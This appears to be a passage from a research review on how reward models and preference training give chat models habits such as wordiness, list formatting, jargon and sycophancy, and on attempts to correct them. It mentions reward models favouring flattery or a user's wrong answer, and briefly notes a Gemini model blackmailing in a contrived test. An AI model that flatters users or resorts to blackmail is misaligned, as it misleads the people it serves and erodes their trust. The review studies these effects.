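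Real judges would eventually tire of longer answers, but a reward model can't learn when that happens from a dataset with few very long answers. Some developers also train in several rounds, which can compound the effect. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses a DPO-trained model's own reward to label pairs of its new answers for another round. Without a correction, the winning answers in these pairs were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones, and the next round reinforces the winning answers. In the idealised example, a second round with the same reward and β would add another 2.0 standard deviations.

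*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves a more general result. Let g be how strongly an answer shows some behaviour. Then

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers and Z is the average of exp(r/β). A behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it tend to have a higher value of exp(r/β).

For a feature that is either present or absent, the change also depends on how common the feature was before training. Suppose an answer with a list beats an otherwise equal answer 60% of the time. At β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a list by about 7.6. A model that used lists in 20% of its answers would use them in 65% after training, while one that used them in 1% would use them in only 7%. This process can amplify an existing habit but can't create one, because a model that never used lists would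 still never use them.

The formula also shows why a reward model's average scores can mislead. With a strong drift penalty, sycophancy increases if answers that agree with a user's error score higher on average than corrections. With a weak penalty, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so a few answers that agree with the error and have extremely high scores can make sycophancy more common, even if corrections score higher on average.

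Developers can also skip the training and use the reward model to pick the best of several answers, which depends only on how the scores rank. If the reward model scored only length, it would pick the longest of 16 answers whether judges preferred longer answers 51% or 99% of the time, and that answer would be about 1.8 standard deviations longer than average. Real reward models also score other qualities, so the strength of the preference for length does matter, but only relative to the strength of the preferences for those qualities.

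### Rules for new answers, memory for the exceptions

A reward model can also exaggerate the labels it learns from. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for preference pairs that a reward model memorises instead of predicting from a general rule. They trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of PRISM, then did the same with Community Alignment. Each pair appeared in 20 of the subsets and was missing from five. They scored how much the models memorised each pair as

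average P(correct choice | pair in training) − average P(correct choice | pair left out)

They then measured 84 features of each answer, such as its complexity and politeness, and tested which ones predicted this score.

When a pair followed a simple rule, such as "the longer answer wins", the reward models usually got it right without having been trained on it. They tended to memorise pairs that broke the rule, including some in which the chosen answer was a single word. They also had to memorise pairs in which a refusal won, though they easily predicted wins for compliant answers.

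Memorisation may explain some of the exaggeration. If longer answers win 60% of the time, a reward model that can't memorise has to keep its reward for length modest, or it will be badly wrong about the other 40%. A model that memorises those exceptions can reward length more steeply without increasing its training loss, and it then applies that steeper reward to every new answer. Verhoeven and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the evidence from Singhal and colleagues that reward models' confident mistakes mostly follow length.

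The reward models also memorised patterns that came from how researchers had built the datasets. In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors was which language model had written each answer. The reward models were not given the language models' names, so they must have relied on differences in style. In Community Alignment, they did much worse on unseen pairs from annotators with at most a secondary education. These annotators' English skills and topics were similar to the others', but nearly all of them came from a second recruitment wave aimed at people with less education.

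Such artifacts can spread habits that no judge rewarded, because a reward model that learns to recognise and favour a popular chat model's style may also reward features of that style that made no difference to the judges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect in five reward models, each of which gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that was unusually typical of a particular language model. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

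These results are associations. Verhoeven and colleagues left out each pair only five times, so their estimates are noisy. Their main reward model had just 1 billion parameters, although a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### Five features in four reward models

The paired versions of each answer in the counterfactual test by Bharadwaj and colleagues allow a direct comparison between reward models and people. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were trained on the second version of Skywork. For length, lists and jargon, the researchers took 100 questions from LMArena. For flattery, they generated 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about research on language technology.

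The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time. So the reward models had little preference either way on jargon, which people disliked.

Flattery followed a different pattern. The reward models chose the flattering version somewhat less often than people did. But three commercial models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

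A reward model that learned the labels accurately could still favor lists 89.5% of the time, even though the answer with a list won 65.5% of the time in the training data. The test counts which answer scores higher and ignores the margin, so if two answers differed only in the list, a reward model that had learned the 65.5% exactly would choose the list every time. The gap between the two rates therefore doesn't by itself show that training enlarged the preference.

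The contrast in correlations, +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, is better evidence because both figures come from yes-or-no choices on the same pairs. For some features, though, the human judgments are not very reliable. The published agreement rates imply that the three people judging each pair were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the flattery pairs. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous 25% of the time, or somewhat less often if they could also call a tie, as these judges could. Agreement was highest for vagueness, but the judges for that feature were three of the researchers.

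### Who labelled the Skywork pairs?

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the chosen answers in Skywork as the ones that human annotators selected. For most of the collection, this is wrong. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the sources of its first version:

| Source | Pairs | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie, with answers by Llama 3 and 3.1 models | 59,539 | Scores from ArmoRM, another reward model |
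| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People's ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | A rule that prefers refusal if the request is harmful and compliance if it isn't |

A reward model therefore labelled 73% of the pairs, while only 9% of the labels came from people rating the answers for helpfulness. The second version may differ somewhat, but the preference for lists in the 2,500 audited pairs probably comes largely from ArmoRM. In addition, about half of the Magpie pairs are maths problems, for which a numbered list of steps is often sensible.

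Liu and colleagues had noticed that ArmoRM could be biased. It often scored answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters higher than those from models with 70 billion, so they lowered the smaller model's scores by hand before selecting pairs.

Using a reward model as the judge can strengthen a habit further. If ArmoRM exaggerates a preference in its training data, its labels carry the exaggeration into Skywork, and reward models trained on Skywork may exaggerate it again. In an audit of Skywork, the exaggerated preference would count as a property of the dataset, even though no group of people ever had a preference that strong.

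### Adding counterexamples

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds training pairs that contradict the unwanted preference. They found Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, then had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. In the jargon pairs, for example, a plain answer was preferred to a worse answer full of jargon. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, added some ordinary LMArena pairs for lists and jargon, and trained the existing reward models further on the combined data.

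| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 points | −17.0 points | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 points | −3.4 points | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 points | +3.8 points | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 points | +4.7 points | −5.4 to +14.9 |

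On average, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. But the improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, although either change could be due to chance.

One would expect a rise for these two features. The reward models already chose lists about as often as people did, and chose flattery less often, so the counterexamples pushed them away from people's preferences. Developers therefore need to check whether people share a preference before correcting it. The length result has a different problem. If people's own choices between the long and short versions are close to random, no correction can make a reward model agree closely with them.

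Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the corrected reward models with the originals, not with reward models given the same amount of ordinary extra data. The missing comparison matters because ordinary extra training accounted for about half of the improvement in Leng and colleagues' experiment on stated confidence.

### Other corrections for length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each unit of length. One version, which *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses for comparison, is

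corrected reward = r − 0.001 × length

This penalty deducts as much for a useful sentence as for padding, and it may not shorten answers much. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tried a similar penalty on a model trained with repeated rounds of DPO, and the average answer length fell only from 1,709 to 1,689. A version of DPO with a length term, which Park and colleagues had proposed, reduced it to 1,613.

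*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* reports a much larger effect from a tuned penalty, which changed the average length gap between winning and losing answers from 1,031 characters to −21. That gap was measured in the pairs used for the next round of training, not in the finished model's answers, and removing it from the pairs doesn't guarantee that the model will write shorter answers.

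Other researchers try to train the reward model to separate length from content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, create two kinds of answer pairs. In one, the answers have the same meaning but different lengths, which shows whether length alone can reverse the reward model's choice. In the other, the answers have similar lengths but differ in content, for instance because one omits a detail or includes a false one. Training on pairs of similar length should teach the reward model to judge content, since length can't explain the label.

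Kim and colleagues assume that when two answers are about equally long, any preference between them reflects the quality of their content. This is doubtful because answers of equal length can still differ in formatting or confidence. A reward model could stop relying on length and rely more on bold text. Kim and colleagues report less length bias and more concise answers from the resulting chat model.

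Cai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, reverse the usual comparison. Their reward model compares two prompts for the same answer:

P(prompt A fits better than prompt B | answer) = σ(r(A, answer) − r(B, answer))

The reward model compares the same answer under two prompts, the original and a version with an added length requirement. A chosen answer is treated as a better fit for the original prompt, which makes sense if the answer breaks the requirement. A rejected answer is treated as a better fit for the prompt with the requirement, which makes sense if the answer meets it. Since the answer is the same in both cases, its length alone can't raise one score above the other, and the model has to learn length as something a user may ask for. Cai and colleagues report that their method produces better and shorter answers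 than competing methods.

### When the correction goes too far

Developers have also selected training data to remove the preference for length, but some of the resulting reward models seem to have the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on primary-school maths problems, each with a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect answer of about 184 words, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it is padded.

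An older reward model from the OpenAssistant project did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data selected to prevent a preference for length, did worse when the correct answer was padded, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

The padding may be partly to blame, since a language model wrote it and could have made the answers confusing. Fein and colleagues also didn't train matching reward models on unselected data, so they can't be sure that the selection caused the reversal. The bias also depends on the task, so a single figure for length bias can hide errors in both directions. On a broader test, one of the newer Skywork reward models still gave longer answers higher scores, with a correlation of 0.267, although longer answers may have been better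 there.

Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models without retraining them. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between padded and concise correct answers, then removed that component from the model's activity whenever it scored an answer. This reduced the bias in both the older and the newer models, and average accuracy on the broader test fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

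The same approach didn't work for sycophancy. The five reward models preferred a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time when the user suggested it, even though they could otherwise get the question right. Removing the component associated with agreement also made them less likely to agree when the user was right, or caused other problems.

### Why a successful correction doesn't reveal the source

Suppose a reward model scores any answer higher if it contains a list. It may have learned this preference entirely from the preference dataset, or inherited most of it from the underlying language model. In either case, enough counterexamples can remove the preference, and the corrected models would behave the same way. A successful correction therefore shows that new data can change the preference, but not where the preference came from.

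A successful correction doesn't show where a bias came from. Leng and colleagues used preference pairs to correct a bias towards high confidence scores that the original labels had probably not taught directly. The correction by Fein and colleagues acts on the reward model's internal activity and leaves the training data unchanged. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) changes neither the data nor the reward model. It estimates the effect of length from a batch of scored answers and removes that effect from the scores.

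An experiment with Skywork comes closer to testing the data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, kept every pair and label but changed how much each pair counted. They first trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on the original data, then sampled many slight variations of the model. If the variations that fitted a pair well also did well on a test, giving that pair more weight should improve the test result. They calculated this expected effect for every pair, chose weights that should make the model rely less on style, and retrained it from the same starting point.

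The test is a choice between a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in one of three styles: short, detailed, or detailed and formatted. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

| Training data | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Incorrect answer more elaborate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Skywork | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted Skywork | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

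With the original data, the reward model did worse than chance when the incorrect answer was more elaborate. After reweighting, the gap between the first and third columns fell from 45.2 points to 17.0, so the model relied less on style. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, so it did not become better at recognising correct answers.

This partly fills a gap left by Bharadwaj and colleagues, who did not train a reward model on a rebalanced version of Skywork. Without being recalculated, the weights also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters and, to some extent, in a Llama model. They therefore seem to reflect a property of the data and not just of one reward model.

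But Wang and colleagues chose the weights to produce a particular result on this test, so the reweighted data isn't a neutral version of Skywork. It may work by counteracting a bias the language model already had. They compare their result with SteerRM, a method that alters a finished reward model without training it. SteerRM raised accuracy in the hardest case by 10.3 points on a different reward model, not far below the 14.2 from reweighting.

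Testing whether a preference comes from the data requires removing the suspected pattern without adding examples that teach the opposite. If a reward model trained on the remaining data still favours lists, the preference probably came from somewhere else. The deletion experiment by Zhang and colleagues came close to this test for bold text and lists in UltraFeedback. The preference disappeared, so the underlying Llama model had probably supplied little of it. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran no equivalent test for jargon or vagueness, the two features that their counterexamples corrected best.

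## Could the habits come from somewhere else?

Before preference training, a chat model learns from a huge collection of text (pretraining) and from example answers (supervised fine-tuning). A habit that many models share could have entered at either stage. It could also come from the models that wrote the answers in preference datasets, the AI systems that judged those answers, or tastes that most people have in common. Each source would produce a different pattern of similarities between models.

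### Pretraining

If a habit comes from pretraining, models built on the same base model should share it however their developers train them later. Different base models should also stay different after identical later training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested this by swapping training data between Google's T5-11B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-7B.

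Google had fine-tuned T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The Allen Institute had fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu 2, a dataset of conversations between users and assistants. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, for 12 models in total. They then measured 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model to choose an allocation level, with or without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

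To compare the models' overall patterns, they grouped the models first by base model and then by fine-tuning data, and measured how distinct the groups were. On their main measure, 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no separation. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. When they used scores for individual test scenarios instead of one score per bias, the figures were 0.066, 0.034 and 0.006. The base model therefore mattered more, but the fine-tuning data also had a detectable effect. Even the groups based on base model were loose, since models with different base models were on average only about 12% further apart than models with the same one.

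To save money, Itzhak and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Such light training might have skewed the result by leaving more of the base model's behaviour intact. But they found the same grouping in six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned in full, on Tulu 2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

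The results also suggest that a bias can depend on both pretraining and fine-tuning. One test measured how far a model's prior beliefs distort its judgement of valid arguments. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, both close to zero. After fine-tuning on their usual data, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the data were swapped, most models were still biased in the direction their base model had shown after fine-tuning on its usual data. So the base model seems to have set the direction of the bias, although the bias hardly appeared until fine-tuning.

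The results from Itzhak and colleagues are good evidence that shared training data need not make models alike. They are weaker evidence about the habits discussed here, because the study used example answers instead of preference pairs and measured reasoning instead of style. T5 and OLMo also differ in size and design, so the text they learned from may not explain all their differences. Later training can probably teach a model to use bulleted lists more easily than it can change how the model reasons.

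Base models could explain a habit that models from many developers share only if the base models have it too, perhaps because they all learned from similar web text. Deference to a user's suggested answer fits this explanation, since every base model in the study by Yao and colleagues already showed it. Lists may fit too, but bold text doesn't, because the fine-tuned Llama model that Zhang and colleagues started from often used lists and almost never used bold.

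### Reward models with different starting points

Pretraining can also affect what a reward model learns from preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Meta's Llama gave them to words about achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom".

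These reward models differed in their training as well as their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from small chat versions of Gemma and Llama and used identical settings and data. With 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. A different collection of preference pairs made little difference. More pairs narrowed the gap further, but it became small only with about 100,000 or more. Even with that many pairs, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the others.

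At least some of the difference was there before chat training, because the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to these words. The developers' own training of the chat versions could have added to it.

By this standard, a dataset the size of Skywork is too small to override the base model, while HH-RLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture might be large enough. The threshold is probably much lower for formatting, because many preference pairs contain one answer with a list and one without, while few involve a choice between love and freedom. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a few hundred consistent pairs were enough to give a reward model a strong preference for bold text.

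Christian and colleagues also compared the small chat versions of Gemma and Llama directly, by calculating which opening tokens most distinguished their answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. Llama's most distinctive token was "Freedom", while Gemma's was the pair of asterisks that begins bold text in Markdown, ahead of "Love". Google's chat training could explain the asterisks as easily as pretraining could. Either way, two popular starting points for reward models already differ in formatting, so a developer who trains both on one preference dataset shouldn't assume they will end up with the same style.

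### Copying other chat models

The habits could also come from supervised fine-tuning. If many developers fine-tune on answers from a few leading chat models, their models will pick up the style of those answers before any training on preference labels. The habits should then appear during supervised fine-tuning and resemble those of the particular chat model that wrote the examples.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in how models discuss contested topics. They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic examples. They then asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as abortion and immigration, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

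Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point but the supportive share by 15. The models were evidently copying their examples, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5. A model could therefore learn to avoid taking sides from another company's chatbot, without any annotator having preferred neutral answers.

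They next trained these models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using DPO, PPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO. They report that preference training hardly changed the models' stances, which is true of many of their results but not all. On UltraFeedback, the share of supportive answers about climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 points with SimPO.

They argue that the changes are small because the chosen and rejected answers usually take similar positions. To test this, they had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the labels favoured the supportive answers, DPO raised the small Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points. PPO had almost no effect even with these pairs. They attribute this to PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model.

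Bhatia and colleagues observe that most pairs in the two public datasets differ in things like length, tone and writing style. These datasets should therefore affect a model's style much more than its opinions. Studies that trace a model's values to pretraining or fine-tuning don't show that its wordiness or formatting has the same source.

There is direct evidence of one verbal habit arising from imitation. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on OLMo 2, associates synthetic fine-tuning examples that mentioned a date cutoff (the point at which a model's knowledge ends) with models inventing cutoff dates and opening their answers with "As an AI language model...". The developers removed these examples from the data for two of the four model sizes. This is an observation, not a controlled test, but it would explain a habit that the judges of PRISM and the Tulu 3 mixture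 disliked.

### Length at each stage of training

Evidence from the fully open models points more towards preference training as the cause of long answers. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the Allen Institute's own report, also shows Tulu 2's answers getting longer during DPO, and Lu and colleagues found an increase of 40–45% when they repeated that stage on the 13-billion-parameter model. Imitation therefore can't account for all of these models' wordiness.

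OLMo 3 is a better comparison because its developers changed more than one stage. They built the ordinary chat version, called Instruct, by further fine-tuning a model that had learned to write out long chains of reasoning. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Instruct's answers after fine-tuning were short and showed no trace of the earlier reasoning, and that starting from the reasoning model barely affected their average length. This is evidence against the idea that models simply keep the length of everything they imitate, which would have made Instruct wordy.

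The DPO stage had a larger effect on the length of OLMo 3's answers. The unfiltered preference data favoured longer answers, and when the developers controlled for length during DPO, the model's answers became substantially shorter. This lowered its test scores at first, but the model with shorter answers did better after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

Earlier training can still limit what DPO does. When Lu and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on a Llama 3 chat model that Meta had already fully trained, the model's answers stayed about the same length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* reports increases in answer length of 10–40% for such models as well as for less trained ones, so the limit isn't universal. But the fully trained models started with much longer answers. When a developer builds on a finished chat model, some of the model's wordiness may come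 from preference data that the developer has never seen.

Public evidence about commercial models is rare, but researchers at Google DeepMind describe an experiment on Gemini in a 2026 post, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*. They fine-tuned a Gemini model that had only been pretrained, using Gemini's own mixture of example answers. Most of the safety-related behaviour they studied seemed to come from pretraining and this fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. This surprised them, and they warn against assuming that it holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

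A follow-up from Google DeepMind examines three traits that the fine-tuned Gemini had and other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing examples that displayed an unwanted trait often worked poorly, so a developer can't rule out imitation just because few example answers visibly contain the habit. Rosser and Lee had similar trouble filtering OLMo 3's fine-tuning data.

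### Who wrote the answers, and who judged them

Models could also pick up the habits of the models that wrote the answers in their preference pairs. If so, models whose datasets share writers should share habits, even if the datasets have different judges or none.

A method called delta learning makes this easy to study, because it needs no judge. A developer has a larger and a smaller model answer each prompt, and always labels the larger model's answer as the chosen one. The Allen Institute used some pairs of this kind for OLMo 3. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show what can go wrong. Suppose the larger model uses some feature in a share p₁ of its answers, and the smaller model in a share p₂. If the models write independently, someone who knew only which answers had the feature could guess the labels with accuracy

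½ + ½ · |p₁ − p₂|

Suppose a dataset always marks the larger model's answer as chosen, and the larger model uses bold in 70% of its answers while the smaller one uses it in 30%. Guessing the chosen answer from bold alone, and at random when both or neither answer has it, would be right 70% of the time. A data audit that looked only at pairs where one answer has bold would find an even stronger pattern, with the bold answer chosen 84% of the time, although nobody had expressed a preference for bold. Collecting more pairs from the same two models wouldn't help, because the new pairs would have the same pattern.

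Curci and colleagues took the prompts from an OLMo 2 preference dataset and generated new answers with several pairs of models:

| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Chosen answer is longer | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81.7% | 510 characters |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81.5% | 524 characters |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 723 characters |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 47.7% | 0 characters |
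| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 1B | 43.8% | −8 characters |
| Original dataset: many models | Original dataset: many models | 55.3% | 64 characters |

The chosen answers were usually longer in the Qwen and Gemma data but not in the OLMo 2 data, so an audit of length alone might have found no problem with the OLMo 2 pairs. But for answers to primary-school maths problems, Curci and colleagues could often tell chosen from rejected by formatting. They gave a simple classifier 11 style features, such as bold text and hash signs, but not length. It scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. At least one of these was an OLMo 2 pair.

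They also point out that differences can cancel out across a dataset. If the larger model uses more headings than the smaller one in maths but fewer in conversation, an overall count may show no difference. A chat model could still learn both patterns, because it can distinguish maths from conversation. Any audit that averages over all kinds of prompt has this weakness.

The artifacts seem to affect training. Chat models trained on answers from two models learned to predict the labels far more accurately than with the original data, but they improved less on tests. A small OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 points on four tests after training on the original dataset, but lost 0.1 after training on data from two models. The original dataset also used an AI judge, so the datasets differ in more than the number of models that wrote the answers. To separate these effects, Curci and colleagues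 drew answers from nine models and ranked the models by their general test results, without judging individual answers. Three of the four chat models they trained did better with this data than with data from two models, though the gains were small.

The study didn't measure whether the chat models began to format their answers like the larger writer. It shows that the choice of writers can create a strong artifact and that training behaves as if models exploit it, but it doesn't show that a visible habit results. Blank and colleagues suspect the writer of OLMo 3's training answers as a source of sycophancy for a similar reason.

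If the habits come from a shared judge, models should have habits in common when the same AI system labelled their data, even if different models wrote the answers. This could explain some wordiness, but not how readily Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 give in to an objection. That tendency changed in opposite directions during DPO, although the two models shared a judge. To test the judge's influence directly, researchers could have several AI systems label the same answers and train a separate model on each set of labels.

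### Common human taste

If people share similar tastes, models would develop similar habits even if each developer collected all its own judgements. The agreement between separately collected datasets makes this plausible for lists. Shared taste explains jargon and vagueness poorly, however, because people in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues usually disliked both.

If a habit comes from annotators' taste, it should also change when the annotators do. Researchers could train one model on the choices of the Community Alignment annotators who prefer paragraphs to lists, and another on an equal number of choices by the rest. If the first model wrote more prose, its formatting would have followed its annotators' taste. If both models used lists equally often, the base model or the training method would be a more likely cause.

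### Crossing base models with datasets

The best way to compare these explanations would be to train several base models on each of several preference datasets and measure the style of every resulting model. The base models should be fresh from pretraining, because chat versions already carry the effects of their developers' own preference data. Each would first learn to answer questions from the same examples, written by people so that no chatbot's style enters. Researchers would then count words, lists, bold text, hedges and refusals before and after preference training. For a feature such as lists, they could fit

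log-odds of a list = μ + base model + dataset + interaction

where μ is the average over all the models and the other terms are departures from it. If shared preference data explains the habit, the dataset term should be large, and models trained on the same data should resemble one another. If pretraining explains it, the base-model term should be large. If lists become more common by the same amount with every dataset, common taste is a possible reason, but so is the training method. Repeating the training with randomly assigned labels would help to separate those two, since random labels express nobody's taste.

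The log-odds matter because, as in the earlier idealised example of lists, the same preference can change a model's behaviour by many more percentage points if the model already has the habit than if it hardly has it. The preference multiplies both models' odds by the same factor, so if the first model's odds of using a list were 25 times the second's before training, they would still be 25 times as high afterwards. Two models can therefore learn exactly the same preference from a dataset and remain as far apart in log-odds as they were.

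Murthy, Zhao and colleagues came close to this design in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025). They trained chat versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in all eight combinations of model, dataset (UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF) and training method (DPO or PPO). They measured politeness instead of style. In one scenario, someone asks a speaker for an opinion of a cake that the speaker privately rates from one to five stars, and the model picks the speaker's reply from eight options, such as "not amazing".

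From these choices, Murthy and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to three goals: conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. Qwen gave more weight to the truth than Llama did, regardless of the dataset or training method. Both models gave more weight to the truth when trained on UltraFeedback than on HH-RLHF, and more to the listener's feelings when trained on HH-RLHF. So the dataset moved both models in the same direction, but they still differed from each other, as in the idealised example.

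The comparison has two weaknesses. Each model first imitated the chosen answers in its dataset, so the effect of a dataset includes imitation as well as preference. All the PPO runs also used ArmoRM, a reward model trained partly on both datasets, so they can't isolate the effect of either dataset's labels.

Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) compares the length and Markdown of answers from chat models trained with three different reward models. With the reward model for English, answers became much longer and contained many more headings, lists and bold phrases. With a baseline reward model, length and formatting increased moderately. With the multilingual reward model, answers became slightly shorter. The researchers conclude that people who build preference datasets should check how such features are distributed, because they greatly affect the finished model. This is good evidence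 that the choice of preference data can change style, but the study doesn't compare that effect with the effect of changing the base model.

For refusals, Chehbouni and colleagues had already crossed three base models with three versions of HH-RLHF. The table sets their experiment beside the others.

| Study | Base models | Preference data | Behaviour measured | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
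| Christian and colleagues | Llama, Gemma, Qwen | Skywork, Unified Feedback | Reward for words about values | Base model |
| Murthy and colleagues | Llama, Qwen | UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF | Politeness | Base model |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Llama, Qwen | UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF | Opinions on contested topics | Fine-tuning examples |
| Chehbouni and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia, OPT | Three versions of HH-RLHF | Refusals | Dataset, including imitation of its chosen answers |
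| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Not compared | Data behind three reward models | Length and Markdown | Not tested against base model |

The base model or the fine-tuning examples mattered most for values and opinions, which rarely differ between the two answers in a pair. Refusals often differ within a pair, and they depended most on the dataset. Length and formatting also vary a lot within pairs, so they probably behave more like refusals, but none of these studies measured them across both base models and datasets.

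Filling part of that gap would take little work. Christian and colleagues have published their reward models, including versions saved during training. Anyone could give these models pairs of answers that differ only in bold text or lists, and see whether the Gemma and Llama versions learned the same preference from the same data.
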